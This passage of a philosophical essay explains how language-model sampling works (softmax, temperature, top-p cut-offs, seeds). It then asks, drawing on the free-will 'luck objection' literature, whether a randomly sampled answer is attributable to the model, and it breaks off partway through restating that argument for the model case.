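# Randomness in sampling and whether an AI's output is its own

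## What is being asked when we ask whether a sampled answer is the model's own?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a separate, much smaller piece of software picks one, usually with the help of an effectively random number. Because of this process, called sampling, the same model can give different answers to the same question. Most of the differences are in wording, but one run may give a true answer and the next a false one that could hurt somebody.

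Philosophers of free will have long asked whether an action is fully a person's own if chance settles which of two things she does. Those who doubt it raise the luck objection. They argue that if nothing about an agent explains why she did one thing rather than the other, then which one she did is luck and not up to her. Chance explicitly enters a language model's output through sampling, so one can ask whether the output is any less the model's own. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, discusses sampling and ownership together. Most of the other relevant arguments come from philosophers writing about humans, so applying them to a model takes some care, first about how chance enters and then about what "its own" could mean.

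### From a prompt to a word

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, set out the steps. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens. The model passes these through many layers of arithmetic and ends with a list of numbers, *h*, which carries whatever the prompt contributes to the prediction of the next token. Every token in the model's vocabulary, which typically runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, has its own list of numbers, *w*, which training set and which no longer changes. The model compares the two lists to get a score for each token *i*:

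$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

Here *b* is another constant the model learned in training. The same token can score high after one prompt and low after another because *h* changes with the prompt.

Scores can be negative, and they do not add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. A formula known as the softmax converts them:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

*T* is the temperature, a setting that the developer or the user controls and the model does not learn. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, which concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, while a high temperature narrows the gaps and leaves more probability for lower-scoring tokens.

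To choose a token from these probabilities, the sampler takes a number *u* between 0 and 1, adds up the probabilities down the list of tokens, and stops at the first token that brings the running total above *u*. A token with probability 0.2 takes up a fifth of the range from 0 to 1, so if *u* is spread evenly over that range, the sampler picks that token a fifth of the time. The draw is the number *u* together with the resulting selection.

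Suppose someone asks a model whether two medicines are safe to take together, and they are not. The model gives a probability of 0.97 to "No", which is true, and 0.03 to "Yes", which is false and could put the person in hospital. (A real model would also give a little probability to thousands of other tokens.) With "No" listed first, a random draw between 0 and 1 yields "No" if it falls below 0.97 and "Yes" otherwise, so 0.42 yields "No" and 0.98 yields "Yes". If a thousand people ask this question, about thirty of them get the dangerous answer, though nothing in their questions differs from the rest.

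The number 0.98 has no meaning of its own here. If the software had listed "Yes" first, the running total would have been 0.03 after "Yes" and 1 after "No". Both 0.42 and 0.98 would then have yielded "No", while a draw of 0.01 would have yielded "Yes". The order of the list changes which numbers go with which word, but not the probabilities.

Temperature does change the probabilities. If the true answer has a probability of 0.97 and the false one 0.03 at a temperature of 1, the odds are about 32 to 1. Halving the temperature doubles the gap between the two answers' scaled scores, which squares the odds to roughly 1,045 to 1 and lowers the probability of the false answer to about 0.1%. Doubling the temperature halves the gap and makes the false answer more likely.

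| Temperature | Probability of "No" | Probability of "Yes" | A draw of 0.42 yields | A draw of 0.98 yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (likeliest token always) | 1 | 0 | No | No |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.001 | No | No |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 | No | Yes |

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so in practice the software skips the draw and takes the most likely token. This is called greedy decoding. In the medicine example, greedy decoding always gives the truth, but only because the truth is the most likely token. If the two probabilities were swapped, the model would give the harmful answer to all thousand people.

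Developers also use cut-offs. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. If *p* is 0.95, "No" is enough on its own and "Yes" becomes impossible, but if *p* is 0.99, "Yes" keeps its full 3% chance. So whether the false answer can occur depends on a setting someone chose, as well as on anything the model learned about medicines.

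### Seeds, and the many draws in one answer

The number *u* normally comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure whose numbers look random. Its starting value, the seed, fixes every number that follows. Suppose seed 1 makes the first number 0.42 and seed 2 makes it 0.98. If two people put the medicine question to the same model under the same settings, one with seed 1 and the other with seed 2, they get opposite answers, and the seed is the only difference between the runs. Repeating the run with seed 2 always gives "Yes" again.

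Hydari and Iqbal give two correct descriptions of a sampled output. If the random number generator's state is not specified, the output is a sample from a probability distribution. Once that state is fixed, along with the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the prompt, the settings and the details of the arithmetic, the output is a function of its inputs, as in any other computation. To demonstrate this, they load two copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, give each its own generator started from the same seed, and check that the two sampled texts match token for token. Reruns on commercial services can differ even at temperature zero because servers process requests in changing batches.

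The medicine example has one draw, but an ordinary answer has hundreds, one for each token. The model computes the probabilities for each token from the text so far, so if it draws "Yes" first, it computes the rest of the answer from a text that includes "Yes". *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) represents the possible answers as a tree. The root is the empty answer, each branch adds a token with its probability, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. All the answers a model might give to a prompt, each with its probability, make up the model's output distribution for that prompt. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of Scotland may answer Edinburgh, in one of several phrasings, or Glasgow, depending only on the draws.

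Small chances add up over many draws. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) supposes a 3% chance of an implausible token at each step, with no cut-off. The chance of avoiding one over 500 tokens is then 0.97^500, or about one in four million. The paper's claim that one such token derails everything after it is too strong as a general rule, since plenty of unlikely tokens are harmless turns of phrase and the text recovers from them. An unlikely token can matter more when it decides between answers like "Yes" and "No", and more still when software acts on the text. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-support example, a few different tokens turn a command to look up an order into a command to pass the case to a human.

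### Three senses of "its own"

People who ask whether the "Yes" was the model's own may mean any of three things, and the answers need not agree.

People who ask whether a sampled answer is the model's own may mean only that this system, and no other, produced it. Even a thermometer produces its own reading in this sense, and Keshet uses that example to show how little follows. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake, because the reading never meant anything to it. Human beings can also cause things that are not theirs in any fuller sense. Keshet's example is a person who injures somebody during an epileptic seizure. The arm was hers, and so was the movement in a bodily sense, but it expressed no commitment of hers, and we do not ordinarily judge her as we would a person who struck out on purpose.

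The seizure lacks attributability. The term comes from the philosopher Gary Watson's 1996 essay "Two Faces of Responsibility", a reply to Susan Wolf. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Wolf had argued against theories on which people are responsible for whatever comes from their "real self", meaning the desires they endorse or that accord with their values. She thought that tracing a bad act to a bad self was a superficial kind of assessment. Watson replied that it can go deep, since an act that comes from what a person values shows something about where she stands. An act is attributable to an agent, then, when it is her own in the sense that it expresses her values or judgments.

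Watson agreed with Wolf that there is more to responsibility than this. We also make demands on one another and respond adversely when people fail to meet them. To be accountable in this sense is to be a fit target for blame, sanction or a demand for redress. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, sums up Watson's test for accountability as whether sanctions are fairly applied to the person as a consequence of the act. Wolf's best-known case shows why that could be a separate question from whether the act is attributable to the person. JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, grows up to be the same kind of tyrant and is content to be one. In Watson's terms his cruelties are plainly attributable to him, because they express what he values. Wolf thinks it may still be unfair to hold him responsible, since his upbringing left him unable to see that they were wrong.

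The philosopher David Shoemaker's 2011 paper, *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, places answerability between Watson's two faces of responsibility. His 2015 book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, ties attributability to the agent's character, answerability to judgment, and accountability to regard for other people. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book holds that the same agent may therefore be responsible in one of these ways but not another, and open to some responses but not others. One of Shoemaker's cases is a mother who judges her serial-killer son worthless but cannot stop caring about him. Her care reflects who she is, so it is attributable to her, but Shoemaker thinks it is pointless to ask her to justify it, because it never rested on reasons.

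Angela Smith (2012) rejects this division in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to a paper with the same main title. She argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. In her view, the mother's care does rest on reasons. A woman who had given the boy up at birth and never seen him again would presumably not feel it, so the shared history must be part of the reason the mother does. Smith admits that she sees no way to settle such cases by argument, but her test is still useful: we are responsible for whatever it makes sense to ask us to justify. Smith is not responsible for her height, for example, because "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation.

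Smith was not writing about machines, but her test shows what is odd about the sampled "Yes". There is a complete explanation of why the model produced it on this occasion, which is that "No" had a probability of 0.97, "Yes" had 0.03, and the draw was 0.98. Nothing in that explanation is a reason in favour of the answer. Explaining why "Yes" had any probability at all would involve the model's training and whatever it picked up about the two medicines. That 3% could be read as a small part of the system's stance, or as a residue that belongs to nobody. In the rest of the discussion, "own" refers to attributability, taken broadly enough to cover both character and judgment, except where accountability is mentioned by name.

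Accountability for the medicine answer may well lie with people, whatever we decide about attributability. Keshet holds that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. A principle from Carolina Sartorio, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how that could work. It holds that an agent who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided that she knew or should have known the likely consequences. Sartorio is writing about human action and its results, and the principle applies easily to a company that runs a medical chatbot. If its staff know that a temperature of 1 gives about thirty harmful answers in a thousand and leave the setting alone, the randomness does not excuse them, even though no one could have predicted which thirty people would be hurt.

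### Which system?

Any claim that an answer is a system's own presupposes that we know which system we mean, and there are several candidates.

The narrowest candidate for the system is the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, an essay on copyright, say that the model proper takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability distribution, not the next token. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) likewise treats the distribution as fixed once training ends and attributes variation in outputs to decoding. If the weights are the system, its output was strictly the probabilities 0.97 and 0.03, and the draw that produced "No" or "Yes" happened outside it.

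A broader definition of the model includes both the weights and the sampler. Cooper and Grimmelmann describe text generation as these two functions working in alternation, which places the random draw inside the system, even though the seed usually comes from outside. The drawback is that changing the temperature may then change the system. Herbold and Lemmerich remark that changing the temperature effectively means using a different language model. They are concerned with measuring uncertainty and don't discuss ownership, but taken literally, their remark means that the same weights at temperatures 1 and 0.5 are two systems, one about thirty times as likely as the other to give the harmful answer. The boundary can be widened further to include the whole commercial product, with its interface and the filters that might catch a "Yes" before it reaches anyone.

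The running conversation is a different kind of candidate. A single set of weights can serve many people at once, and the text so far distinguishes one exchange from the rest. On this view, the draw is unusual because its result becomes part of the thing whose answer we are asking about. When 0.98 comes up, "Yes" enters the text and is part of the conversation from the next token onwards, while the weights stay the same.

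Another candidate for the owner is the trained character. Before release, developers train the model further, in a stage that Cooper and Grimmelmann list separately as alignment, so that it behaves like a conversational assistant, typically helpful and careful about people's safety. If that character is the owner, the natural question is whether the "Yes" is in character, much as friends might say that a cruel remark was unlike the person who made it. In this candidate's favour, it is easier to attribute values and judgment to a character than to a file of numbers. Against it, one may suspect that the character is only a pattern in the outputs, which would be a strange thing to call their owner.

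The verdict can depend on which of these candidates we choose, so an argument that succeeds for the weights may fail for the conversation. There may also be no owner at all. Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can undertake commitments, and that such an agent needs states that mean something to it and the ability to take its actions as its own. He argues that language models have neither, and that their outputs mean something only to the people who read them. On his account, randomness adds indeterminacy but not authorship. But his main reasons would apply equally to a model at temperature zero, where nothing is sampled at random, and they don't address how random sampling would affect ownership in a system that could own its outputs. Each verdict therefore has to be conditional on there being a system that can own anything, and only then can it say whether sampling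 makes the output less that system's own.

### The two questions

Given that condition, the first question is whether the random draw makes an answer less attributable to the model. A fair comparison keeps the weights and prompt fixed, so that the only question is whether a word chosen using a random number expresses the system any less than the same word chosen without one. Comparing the sampled "Yes" with a wiser model's answer would not isolate the effect of the draw, because the models would differ in other ways too.

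Suppose that random sampling does make an answer less the model's own. Whether fixing the seed restores what was lost depends on why the randomness mattered. Under seed 2, the weights, prompt, settings and seed together determine the "Yes", and the same run tomorrow will produce it again. That answers the objection that nothing settled the answer in advance. It doesn't answer the objection that something unrelated to the question settled it, because the seed still has nothing to do with medicines.

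## What is the luck objection in the free-will debate?

The luck objection challenges the libertarian view of free will, which is unrelated to libertarian politics. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Compatibilists hold that people can have free will, or be responsible for what they do, even if determinism is true. Libertarians hold that free will exists and requires determinism to be false. On their view, at least some of our choices are undetermined, so a person's whole past leaves open which way she will go until she chooses. Critics object that such a choice looks more like something that happens to her than something she does.

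Widerker and Schnall (2015), in *On the Luck Objection to Libertarianism*, call the simplest version the Randomness Objection. The critic argues that if earlier events do not determine a decision, the decision is random and therefore not a free action. Libertarians reply that the critic has assumed what he needed to prove, because they believe free decisions are neither determined nor random. Someone who decides to keep a promise, for example, does not experience the decision as a thought that just pops into her head. Critics who use newer versions of the objection try to reach a similar conclusion without assuming that undetermined decisions are random.

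How well a version of the luck objection works depends on which kind of libertarian it is aimed at. Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, sorts libertarians by their account of what causes a free decision. Event-causal libertarians think a person's beliefs, desires and other mental states cause her decision without determining it. Agent-causal libertarians think the person herself causes it, as a thing distinct from her mental states. Non-causal libertarians, such as Widerker and Schnall, think a free decision needs no cause.

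### Alice and the replays

Peter van Inwagen's version comes from his 2000 paper "Free Will Remains a Mystery". Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and she tells the truth. Suppose that her choice was undetermined. God now returns the universe to its state one minute earlier and lets events run on again, and then repeats this many times. In some replays Alice tells the truth and in others she lies. In the passage that a critical article, *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, reprints, she has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times after a hundred replays, and the figures after a thousand are 493 and 508. (The totals come to 101 and 1,001, which fits if he counts the original occasion.)

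Van Inwagen thinks that as the proportion of replays in which Alice tells the truth settles down, anyone watching will become convinced that the outcome of the next replay is a matter of chance. Since the next replay starts from exactly the same state as the original occasion, the original outcome must have been a matter of chance too. If it was a matter of chance whether Alice told the truth, he argues, it was not in her control, and she did not act freely.

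Some critics question the probabilities in van Inwagen's replay story. Buchak (2013), in *Free Acts and Chance*, identifies two premises the story needs before Alice's choice can be compared to a coin toss. The first is that, if indeterminism holds, more replays would make it ever more likely that the ratio of lies to truths converges on some definite number. The second is that, if the ratio would converge, lying and telling the truth each had a definite objective probability before Alice chose. A libertarian can deny that free choices have such probabilities. Widerker and Schnall add that Alice has the power to lie in every replay and may, for all we know, never use it. These replies weaken van Inwagen's story, but the worry behind it remains, because even if Alice's choice had no definite probability, nothing in her past explains why she told the truth this time.

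Pruss (2022) objects to using the replays as evidence. If some possible records would count against Alice's being in control, others must count in favour of it, since evidence cannot support the same conclusion however it turns out. Pruss thinks that the alternatives to a mixed record either count against control or are at best neutral, so a mixed record is neutral or even counts slightly in favour of control. He is right if the replays are supposed to give us new information. Van Inwagen could answer that they only illustrate what indeterminism already implies, but then his argument depends entirely on that implication, and the replays add no support.

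Widerker and Schnall also doubt that viewers would get the impression van Inwagen describes. In each replay they would see Alice weigh the matter and make a choice, and they might well go on thinking that it was up to her every time. Van Inwagen knows this reply and maintains that, after enough replays, viewers would come to see the outcome as a matter of chance. These are different reactions to the same thought experiment, and neither is much of an argument.

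Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame set out van Inwagen's argument that the luck objection also applies to agent-causal libertarianism, the view that Alice herself causes her choice. On this view, everything about Alice and the universe beforehand is consistent with her causing either the brain event that leads to lying or the one that leads to telling the truth. So when God replays the scene, she sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth, and to someone watching the replays, her choice would still look like a matter of luck.

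Van Inwagen supports the argument with a second story, about a promise. In it, he knows something discreditable about his best friend, who is running for office, and the friend begs him not to tell the press. He also knows that there is a 0.43 chance he will tell and a 0.57 chance he will keep silent. He does not see how he could promise in good conscience to keep silent. He thinks anyone who believes he can do something is in a position to promise to do it, so he concludes that he should not regard himself as able to keep silent. Michael Bratman objected that the promise itself might settle what he does, so van Inwagen later stipulated that it would not. Widerker and Schnall reject even the amended argument, because everyone who makes a promise can still break it on a whim, and this doesn't prevent people from promising. Their simpler explanation of the original story is that he can't promise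 because he hasn't made up his mind. An undecided voter also can't promise to vote for a friend's candidate, though she is able to vote for him.

Shabo reports in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that van Inwagen concludes that free will is a mystery. Van Inwagen does not infer that nobody has free will.

### Bob and the late coin toss

Alfred Mele raises the problem by describing a single occasion, without imagining it replayed. Kearns and Mele (2014) retell his story of Bob in *Have Compatibilists Solved the Luck Problem for Libertarians?*. Bob lives in a town where people bet on whether the opening coin toss of a football game will happen on time. He has agreed to toss the coin at noon, but Carl, a gambler, offers him $50 to wait until 12:02. Bob judges it best to keep the agreement, but at noon he decides to toss the coin at 12:02 and to pretend in the meantime to search his pockets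 for it.

According to a typical libertarian, Bob decided freely at noon only if he could have done something else then, given exactly the same past and the same laws of nature. He might have decided to toss the coin at once, or he might still have been thinking. Mele calls these the possible continuations of the past. He asks us to imagine an indeterministic number generator that, every five minutes, can produce any one of many numbers or none. At noon it produced 31, but with the same past it could have produced 17. Both the 31 and Bob's decision were possible continuations that became actual. The difficulty for libertarians is that the other continuations, which they need for Bob to be free, also make him resemble the machine.

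In a fuller version, Bob does his best to talk himself into doing the right thing but still decides to cheat. In another possible world with the same past, the same effort succeeds, and he decides to do the right thing. Before he decided at noon, Bob did what he could to raise the chance of deciding well, but one may doubt whether the decision itself was sufficiently up to him.

Mele has called this the problem of present luck and, more recently, the continuation problem. He uses it to ask libertarians how Bob can have enough control, not to prove them wrong. He compares this to asking for a theodicy, an explanation of why a perfect God would allow the suffering in the world. He worked out his own solution in the 2006 book that tells Bob's story.

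Widerker and Schnall nevertheless find an argument in that book and set it out in twelve steps. The doubtful steps are the move from "nothing before noon explains the difference" to "the difference is just luck", and the move from luck to lack of control. Together these amount to the claim that people control only what prior events explain, which Widerker and Schnall see no reason to accept. They also think the fuller story is misleading, because Bob acted at noon when he decided to delay the toss, either because he changed his mind or because he gave in to temptation. The story suggests instead that his work was over just before noon and that he then had to watch whether his efforts would succeed.

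This helps libertarians against the picture of Bob as helpless, but it does not fully answer Mele, who can agree that Bob decided and still ask how much control Bob had over *which* decision he made.

### Kane on trying and Franklin on control

Robert Kane, an event-causal libertarian, starts from cases in which people succeed at something although their success was undetermined. In one, an assassin aims at a prime minister, and undetermined events in his nervous system may make his arm jerk. If he hits his target, he can't excuse himself by pointing out that he might have missed. In another, a husband brings his arm down on his wife's glass tabletop during a quarrel. If the glass breaks, he broke it, even though that was undetermined until the blow landed. Kane likewise holds that a person who solves a mathematical problem despite undetermined noise in her brain has solved it, though she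 might have failed.

Kane thinks a free choice involves two efforts. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to work sees an assault and can either stop to help or hurry on. Her moral and self-interested reasons are equally strong. Kane thinks she is trying to make both decisions at once, and that each effort acts as noise that hinders the other. Whichever effort succeeds, she has done something she was trying to do, for reasons she had. He calls the ability to bring about any of one's options at will plural voluntary control, and he thinks nobody is responsible for anything unless they had it at some time.

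The assassin case does show that a chance of failure doesn't excuse someone who succeeds. But the assassin has one aim, and chance affects only whether he achieves it. The businesswoman has two, and we want to know why she acts on one rather than the other. If she helps, her effort to help explains her helping, but her effort to get to work would equally have explained her leaving. Neither explains why one effort succeeded and the other failed. Kearns and Mele imagine a man who is trying to decide to raise his right hand and, at the same time, trying to decide to raise his left. I think anyone who doubted that Bob had enough control will doubt that this man does too.

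Christopher Franklin objects to the word "luck" itself. Moore, in *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*, quotes him as holding that an event is lucky for an agent only if it was not under her control. If so, a critic has to show that Bob lacked control before calling his decision lucky. A critic who calls the decision lucky merely because the past left it open, and then infers that Bob lacked control, confuses chance with lack of control. Franklin and Mark Balaguer both hold that a free choice is an undetermined choice that the agent makes for her own reasons. On this view, Bob was able to decide for the sake of the money or for the sake of his promise, and he exercised one of those abilities when he cheated.

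Moore accepts the link between luck and control and tries to show independently that Bob lacks control. Undetermined physical events in Bob's brain, such as the opening of calcium channels at the ends of nerve cells, cause his decision. People have no control over undetermined particles in remote space, and Moore thinks that moving the particles into someone's head would not give her control over them, since she can neither observe nor adjust them. He then adds that anyone who lacks control over the cause of an event lacks control over the event.

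A compatibilist will reject that last principle, because it would also rule out control over any action whose causes lie in a determined brain. It is harder for libertarians to reject because, as Moore notes, it resembles a rule that van Inwagen used to argue that determinism excludes free will. A libertarian who relies on such a rule against compatibilists needs to explain why it fails when the causes are undetermined.

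### Fischer's random machine

John Fischer, who thinks that responsibility does not depend on whether determinism is true, offers libertarians some help. He begins with a deterministic world in which a man deliberates, chooses for his own reasons to raise his hand, and raises it. Fischer supposes that the man's earlier states are connected to his choice in whatever way responsibility requires, and he calls this connection the glue. He then imagines an indeterministic world in which the man's choice comes about in the same way, except that nothing determines it.

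Fischer adds a genuinely random machine to this second world. At the last moment of the man's deliberation, the machine has a fifty per cent chance of doing nothing and a fifty per cent chance of stimulating his brain so that he chooses not to raise his hand. The machine does nothing, and the man chooses as before. Fischer finds it obvious that an idle machine cannot remove the glue, because the glue consists in how the man's own states led to his choice. Yet a critic could point to another world, the same up to that last moment, in which the machine intervened. Fischer concludes that such a difference between worlds does not show that the man lacked the control that responsibility requires.

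Kearns and Mele answer that the chance comes too early. Mele's problem concerns worlds that are exactly alike up to the choice. The machine needs time to act on the brain, so if it intervenes, the worlds already differ before the man chooses. Suppose it needs ten milliseconds and fewer than ten remain before the choice. If his choice is now determined, a typical libertarian will say that it isn't directly free. If it is still open, the machine can no longer affect it, and Mele's question about Bob arises for the man as before. Kearns and Mele also note that a libertarian may reject the first step, since many libertarians deny that the glue can exist in a deterministic world.

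Their answer seems right, and it leaves Fischer with a smaller but useful result. A chance event outside the process by which someone decides, which never touches that process, does not make the decision less his. Mele was asking about chance inside the process, between a person's reasons and his decision. (Daniel Dennett's two-stage model of decision also turns on where chance enters, though he places it earlier, among the considerations that come to mind.)

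Manuel Vargas offers libertarians another reply. Most contemporary compatibilists think people can be responsible whether or not determinism is true, so they must think luck is no threat to undetermined agents. Vargas invites libertarians to borrow whatever answer compatibilists have. Kearns and Mele respond that the compatibilist's answer usually rests on a compatibilist theory of responsibility. A libertarian who adds a requirement of indeterminism to that theory has a different theory, which needs its own support. Compatibilists may also lack a good answer, since Neil Levy argues that luck is a problem for them too.

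### Christine's bet and the No Guidance Argument

The disputes so far keep returning to control, a word that each side uses in its own way. Shabo (2018), in *The Two-Stage Luck Objection*, tries to do without it. He first argues that the choices libertarians call free are what he terms truly random outcomes, and then argues separately that nobody is directly responsible for a truly random outcome. Such an outcome meets four conditions:

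- (a) Immediately before it occurs, the total state of the world and the laws of nature are consistent with something else occurring instead.
- (b) Each possible outcome has a definite objective probability, greater than zero and less than one.
- (c) Neither outcome would be anomalous or exceedingly unlikely in the circumstances.
- (d) Beyond the probabilities and everything that accounts for them, there is no further explanation of which outcome occurs.

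Shabo's example has two chancy steps. Christine can place a large bet by switching on a randomizing machine, which will then go into one of two states. Her switching it on explains why it goes into a state at all, but not why it goes into one state rather than the other, since her act leaves both open. Her decision to switch it on is also chancy. She stands to gain money, but placing the bet would seriously breach a duty to people who have trusted her with their affairs. Immediately before she chooses, she has a 0.55 probability of accepting the bet and a 0.45 probability of declining, and she accepts.

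Those two numbers already reflect all of Christine's relevant beliefs and desires. Event-causal libertarians have nothing else to cite, so they cannot explain why, given the numbers, Christine accepted. Her decision is therefore related to her state of mind in the same way that the machine's state is related to her switching it on. Agent-causal libertarians can add that Christine herself caused the decision, but Shabo leaves their view for another occasion. He also doesn't need exact probabilities, since condition (d) could still hold in substance if the chances were vague.

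So far he has not said that Christine lacked control or was not free. Some libertarians, including Balaguer and Franklin, could grant everything up to this point and reply that a free choice just is a truly random outcome that a person brings about for her reasons. The No Guidance Argument is for them. It has six premises:

1. Christine is responsible for her choice only if she is responsible for choosing as she does, that is, for choosing to accept.
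2. She is responsible for that only if she is subject to normative expectations about which choice she makes.
3. She is subject to those expectations only if others can reasonably hold her to them, for instance by blaming her.
4. They can reasonably hold her to the expectation that she decline only if they can also reasonably expect her to guide her choice by it, which means declining at least partly because she believes that she should.
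5. In her torn state, they can reasonably expect such guidance only if her belief could causally influence the outcome of that state.
6. Her belief could not do so.

So Christine is not directly responsible for accepting the bet. She may still be indirectly responsible, for example because she is to blame for getting into that position.

The first three premises are hard to dispute. For the fourth, Shabo imagines someone who wants above all to do what morality requires. If she lacks the information she needs, through no fault of her own, she has nothing to guide her, and it would be unreasonable to blame her for going wrong. The sixth premise follows from the definition of a truly random outcome. Christine's belief that she ought to decline helped give declining its 0.45 probability. If that belief also influenced which outcome occurred, the outcome would have a further explanation, which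 condition (d) excludes.

That makes the argument depend mostly on the fifth premise. If Christine had declined, her belief would have helped cause her to decline, so she would have guided herself by it. Shabo agrees but points out that the belief would have counted as a cause only because she declined. It gave her no way to make sure that she would. If we blame her for how the choice came out, she can fairly ask how she was supposed to make herself act on the better reasons. Telling her that she would have acted for reasons either way doesn't answer that question.

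A critic can object that the fifth premise requires the belief to guide the choice twice. The belief has already raised the probability of declining to 0.45, and perhaps a belief can give no further guidance to an undetermined choice. Shabo considers a related suggestion, that it is enough if the belief could have influenced the outcome earlier, before Christine was quite so torn. He answers that direct blame attaches to the choice she made while torn, so the guidance has to be available in that state. The belief's earlier influence seems relevant if we blame Christine for being a person whose sense of duty gave her no better than a 0.45 chance of declining. But Shabo means blame for the choice itself, and his demand is more plausible for that kind of blame.

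### Pereboom's disappearing agent

Pereboom returns to control and tries to define which part of it is missing. He takes a decision in which moral reasons favour one option, prudential reasons favour the other, and the two are equally strong. For an event-causal libertarian, the only causes are events such as the agent's having those reasons. These events make the two decisions equally probable but don't settle which one occurs. Since the theory allows no other causes, nothing about the agent settles it. In Pereboom's metaphor, she vanishes at the point where we expect her to settle the matter. He thinks the problem also arises when the reasons are unequal, though exact balance makes it easier to see.

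In Pereboom's sense, an agent settles which option occurs if and only if she determines which one occurs and makes the difference to which one occurs. He allows that the determining need not be causal in every theory, but event-causal libertarians hold that control is causal. Settling does not require indeterminism. If a person's reasons determine her action, and their absence would not have caused it, she has settled whether it occurs.

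Balaguer replies with the example of Ralph, who is torn between staying in Mayberry, where he could marry Robbi Anna, and moving to New York, where he hopes to star on Broadway. Ralph just decides to move. If God replayed the decision a hundred times, Ralph would leave about fifty times and stay the rest, but he would do the choosing every time. He chooses consciously and on purpose, and nothing outside his reasons and thought influences him. Balaguer thinks this is as much authorship and control as anyone could have over a torn decision. Randolph Clarke similarly proposes that making a decision settles whether it is made, which would mean that Ralph settles his.

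Pereboom accepts this use of "settle", but he argues that making the decision is the decision itself, which can't be its own cause. For the event-causal libertarian, Ralph's deciding to leave consists in certain events, such as his wanting to be on Broadway, causing that decision. His wanting to marry Robbi Anna was equally likely to cause the opposite decision. Pereboom asks what settled which set of reasons would take effect, and finds nothing that could have. Mele observes that agents make decisions and sink free throws, while their beliefs and intentions do not. This does not persuade Pereboom, because it is a good description of how we talk, but the event-causal libertarian must still hold that only events cause anything.

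An agent-causal libertarian can say that Ralph himself settles the decision. Pereboom grants that if Ralph caused the decision, he settled it, even though he might have done otherwise with exactly the same past. Pereboom therefore thinks that present luck alone does not rule out responsibility, and that his own objection identifies the real difficulty. Van Inwagen, by contrast, thinks the replays are a problem for agent causation too.

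Pereboom has a separate reason for doubting that there are such agents. If the physical components of certain possible actions each have a probability of about 0.32 under the laws of nature, they should occur close to 32% of the time over a large enough number of cases. If undetermined agents settled each case by their own choices, a total that close to 32% would be a wild coincidence.

### Must there be a reason why this and not that?

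Much of the remaining dispute is about contrastive explanations, which explain why a person did one thing rather than another. "He wanted the money" explains why Bob cheated, but not why he cheated rather than keeping his word, since he wanted the money just as much in the possible world where he kept his word.

Levy argues in his 2011 book *Hard Luck* that responsibility requires a contrastive explanation. When we hold a thief responsible, we hold him responsible for stealing the necklace rather than leaving it, so an account of responsibility must be able to explain why he chose one over the other. Widerker and Schnall reply that Levy confuses explaining the thief's responsibility with explaining his choice. A theory of responsibility has to explain why the thief is responsible for choosing to steal rather than refrain, and it can do that by citing the facts that he knew it was wrong and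 could have refrained. It doesn't have to explain why he chose to steal rather than refrain. They think we would be justified in blaming him even if we knew that no explanation of that choice existed.

This reply shows that Levy's conclusion does not follow from his premise, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. The thief is also easy to blame, because he was tempted and nothing in the story suggests that he did much to resist. Bob, in the fuller version, did everything he could to resist, and blaming him seems less clearly justified, although neither choice has a contrastive explanation. So our reactions to these cases may reflect how hard somebody tried beforehand and tell us little about whether explanation matters.

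Widerker and Schnall's answer would not satisfy Pereboom or Shabo, but neither simply repeats Levy's demand. Pereboom wants the agent to settle the outcome, and an undetermined agent-cause could do that even if nothing in the past explained why she went one way rather than the other. Shabo wants the agent's belief about what she ought to do to be able to influence the outcome of her torn state. He asks why things turned out in the specific way they did, and leaves open whether that question is contrastive. A libertarian who rejects Levy's requirement therefore still has to say whether anything beyond acting for one's own reasons is needed.

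One can also accept such a requirement without believing that responsibility needs determinism. Kearns and Mele point out that a compatibilist may worry about decisions like Bob's, where either choice has a significant chance right up to the end, and still hold people directly responsible for other kinds of decisions. Many of our decisions may not be like Bob's, whether or not determinism is true.

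## Does the luck objection carry over to a model's sampled words?

Van Inwagen's Alice and Mele's Bob are people making up their minds, and neither philosopher was writing about software. To see whether the objection carries over, one can restate it for the medicine question, where "No" is true and has a probability of 0.97, and "Yes" is false, dangerous and has a probability of 0.03. Suppose for now that the draw is a matter of real chance, as if the random numbers came from radioactive decay. Suppose also that there is a system here that can own its answers. The argument would then go like this:

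1. In two runs, the weights, the prompt and the settings are the same, so the model computes the same probabilities.
2. One run yields "No" and the other yields "Yes".
3. Everything about the model is the same in both runs until the selection, so nothing about the model explains why the second run yielded "Yes" rather than "No".
4. If nothing about a system explains why it gave one answer rather than another, then which answer it gave is luck as far as that system is concerned.
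5. What is luck as far as a system is concerned is not attributable to it.
6. So it is not attributable to the model that it answered "Yes" rather than "No".

The first two lines only describe the set-up. The third is true if the model is the weights alone. If the sampler counts as part of the system, the line is false, because the number drawn differs between the runs. A critic can repair it by saying that nothing relevant to medicines differs. The fourth and fifth lines raise the same dispute over luck and control that Franklin has with the critics.

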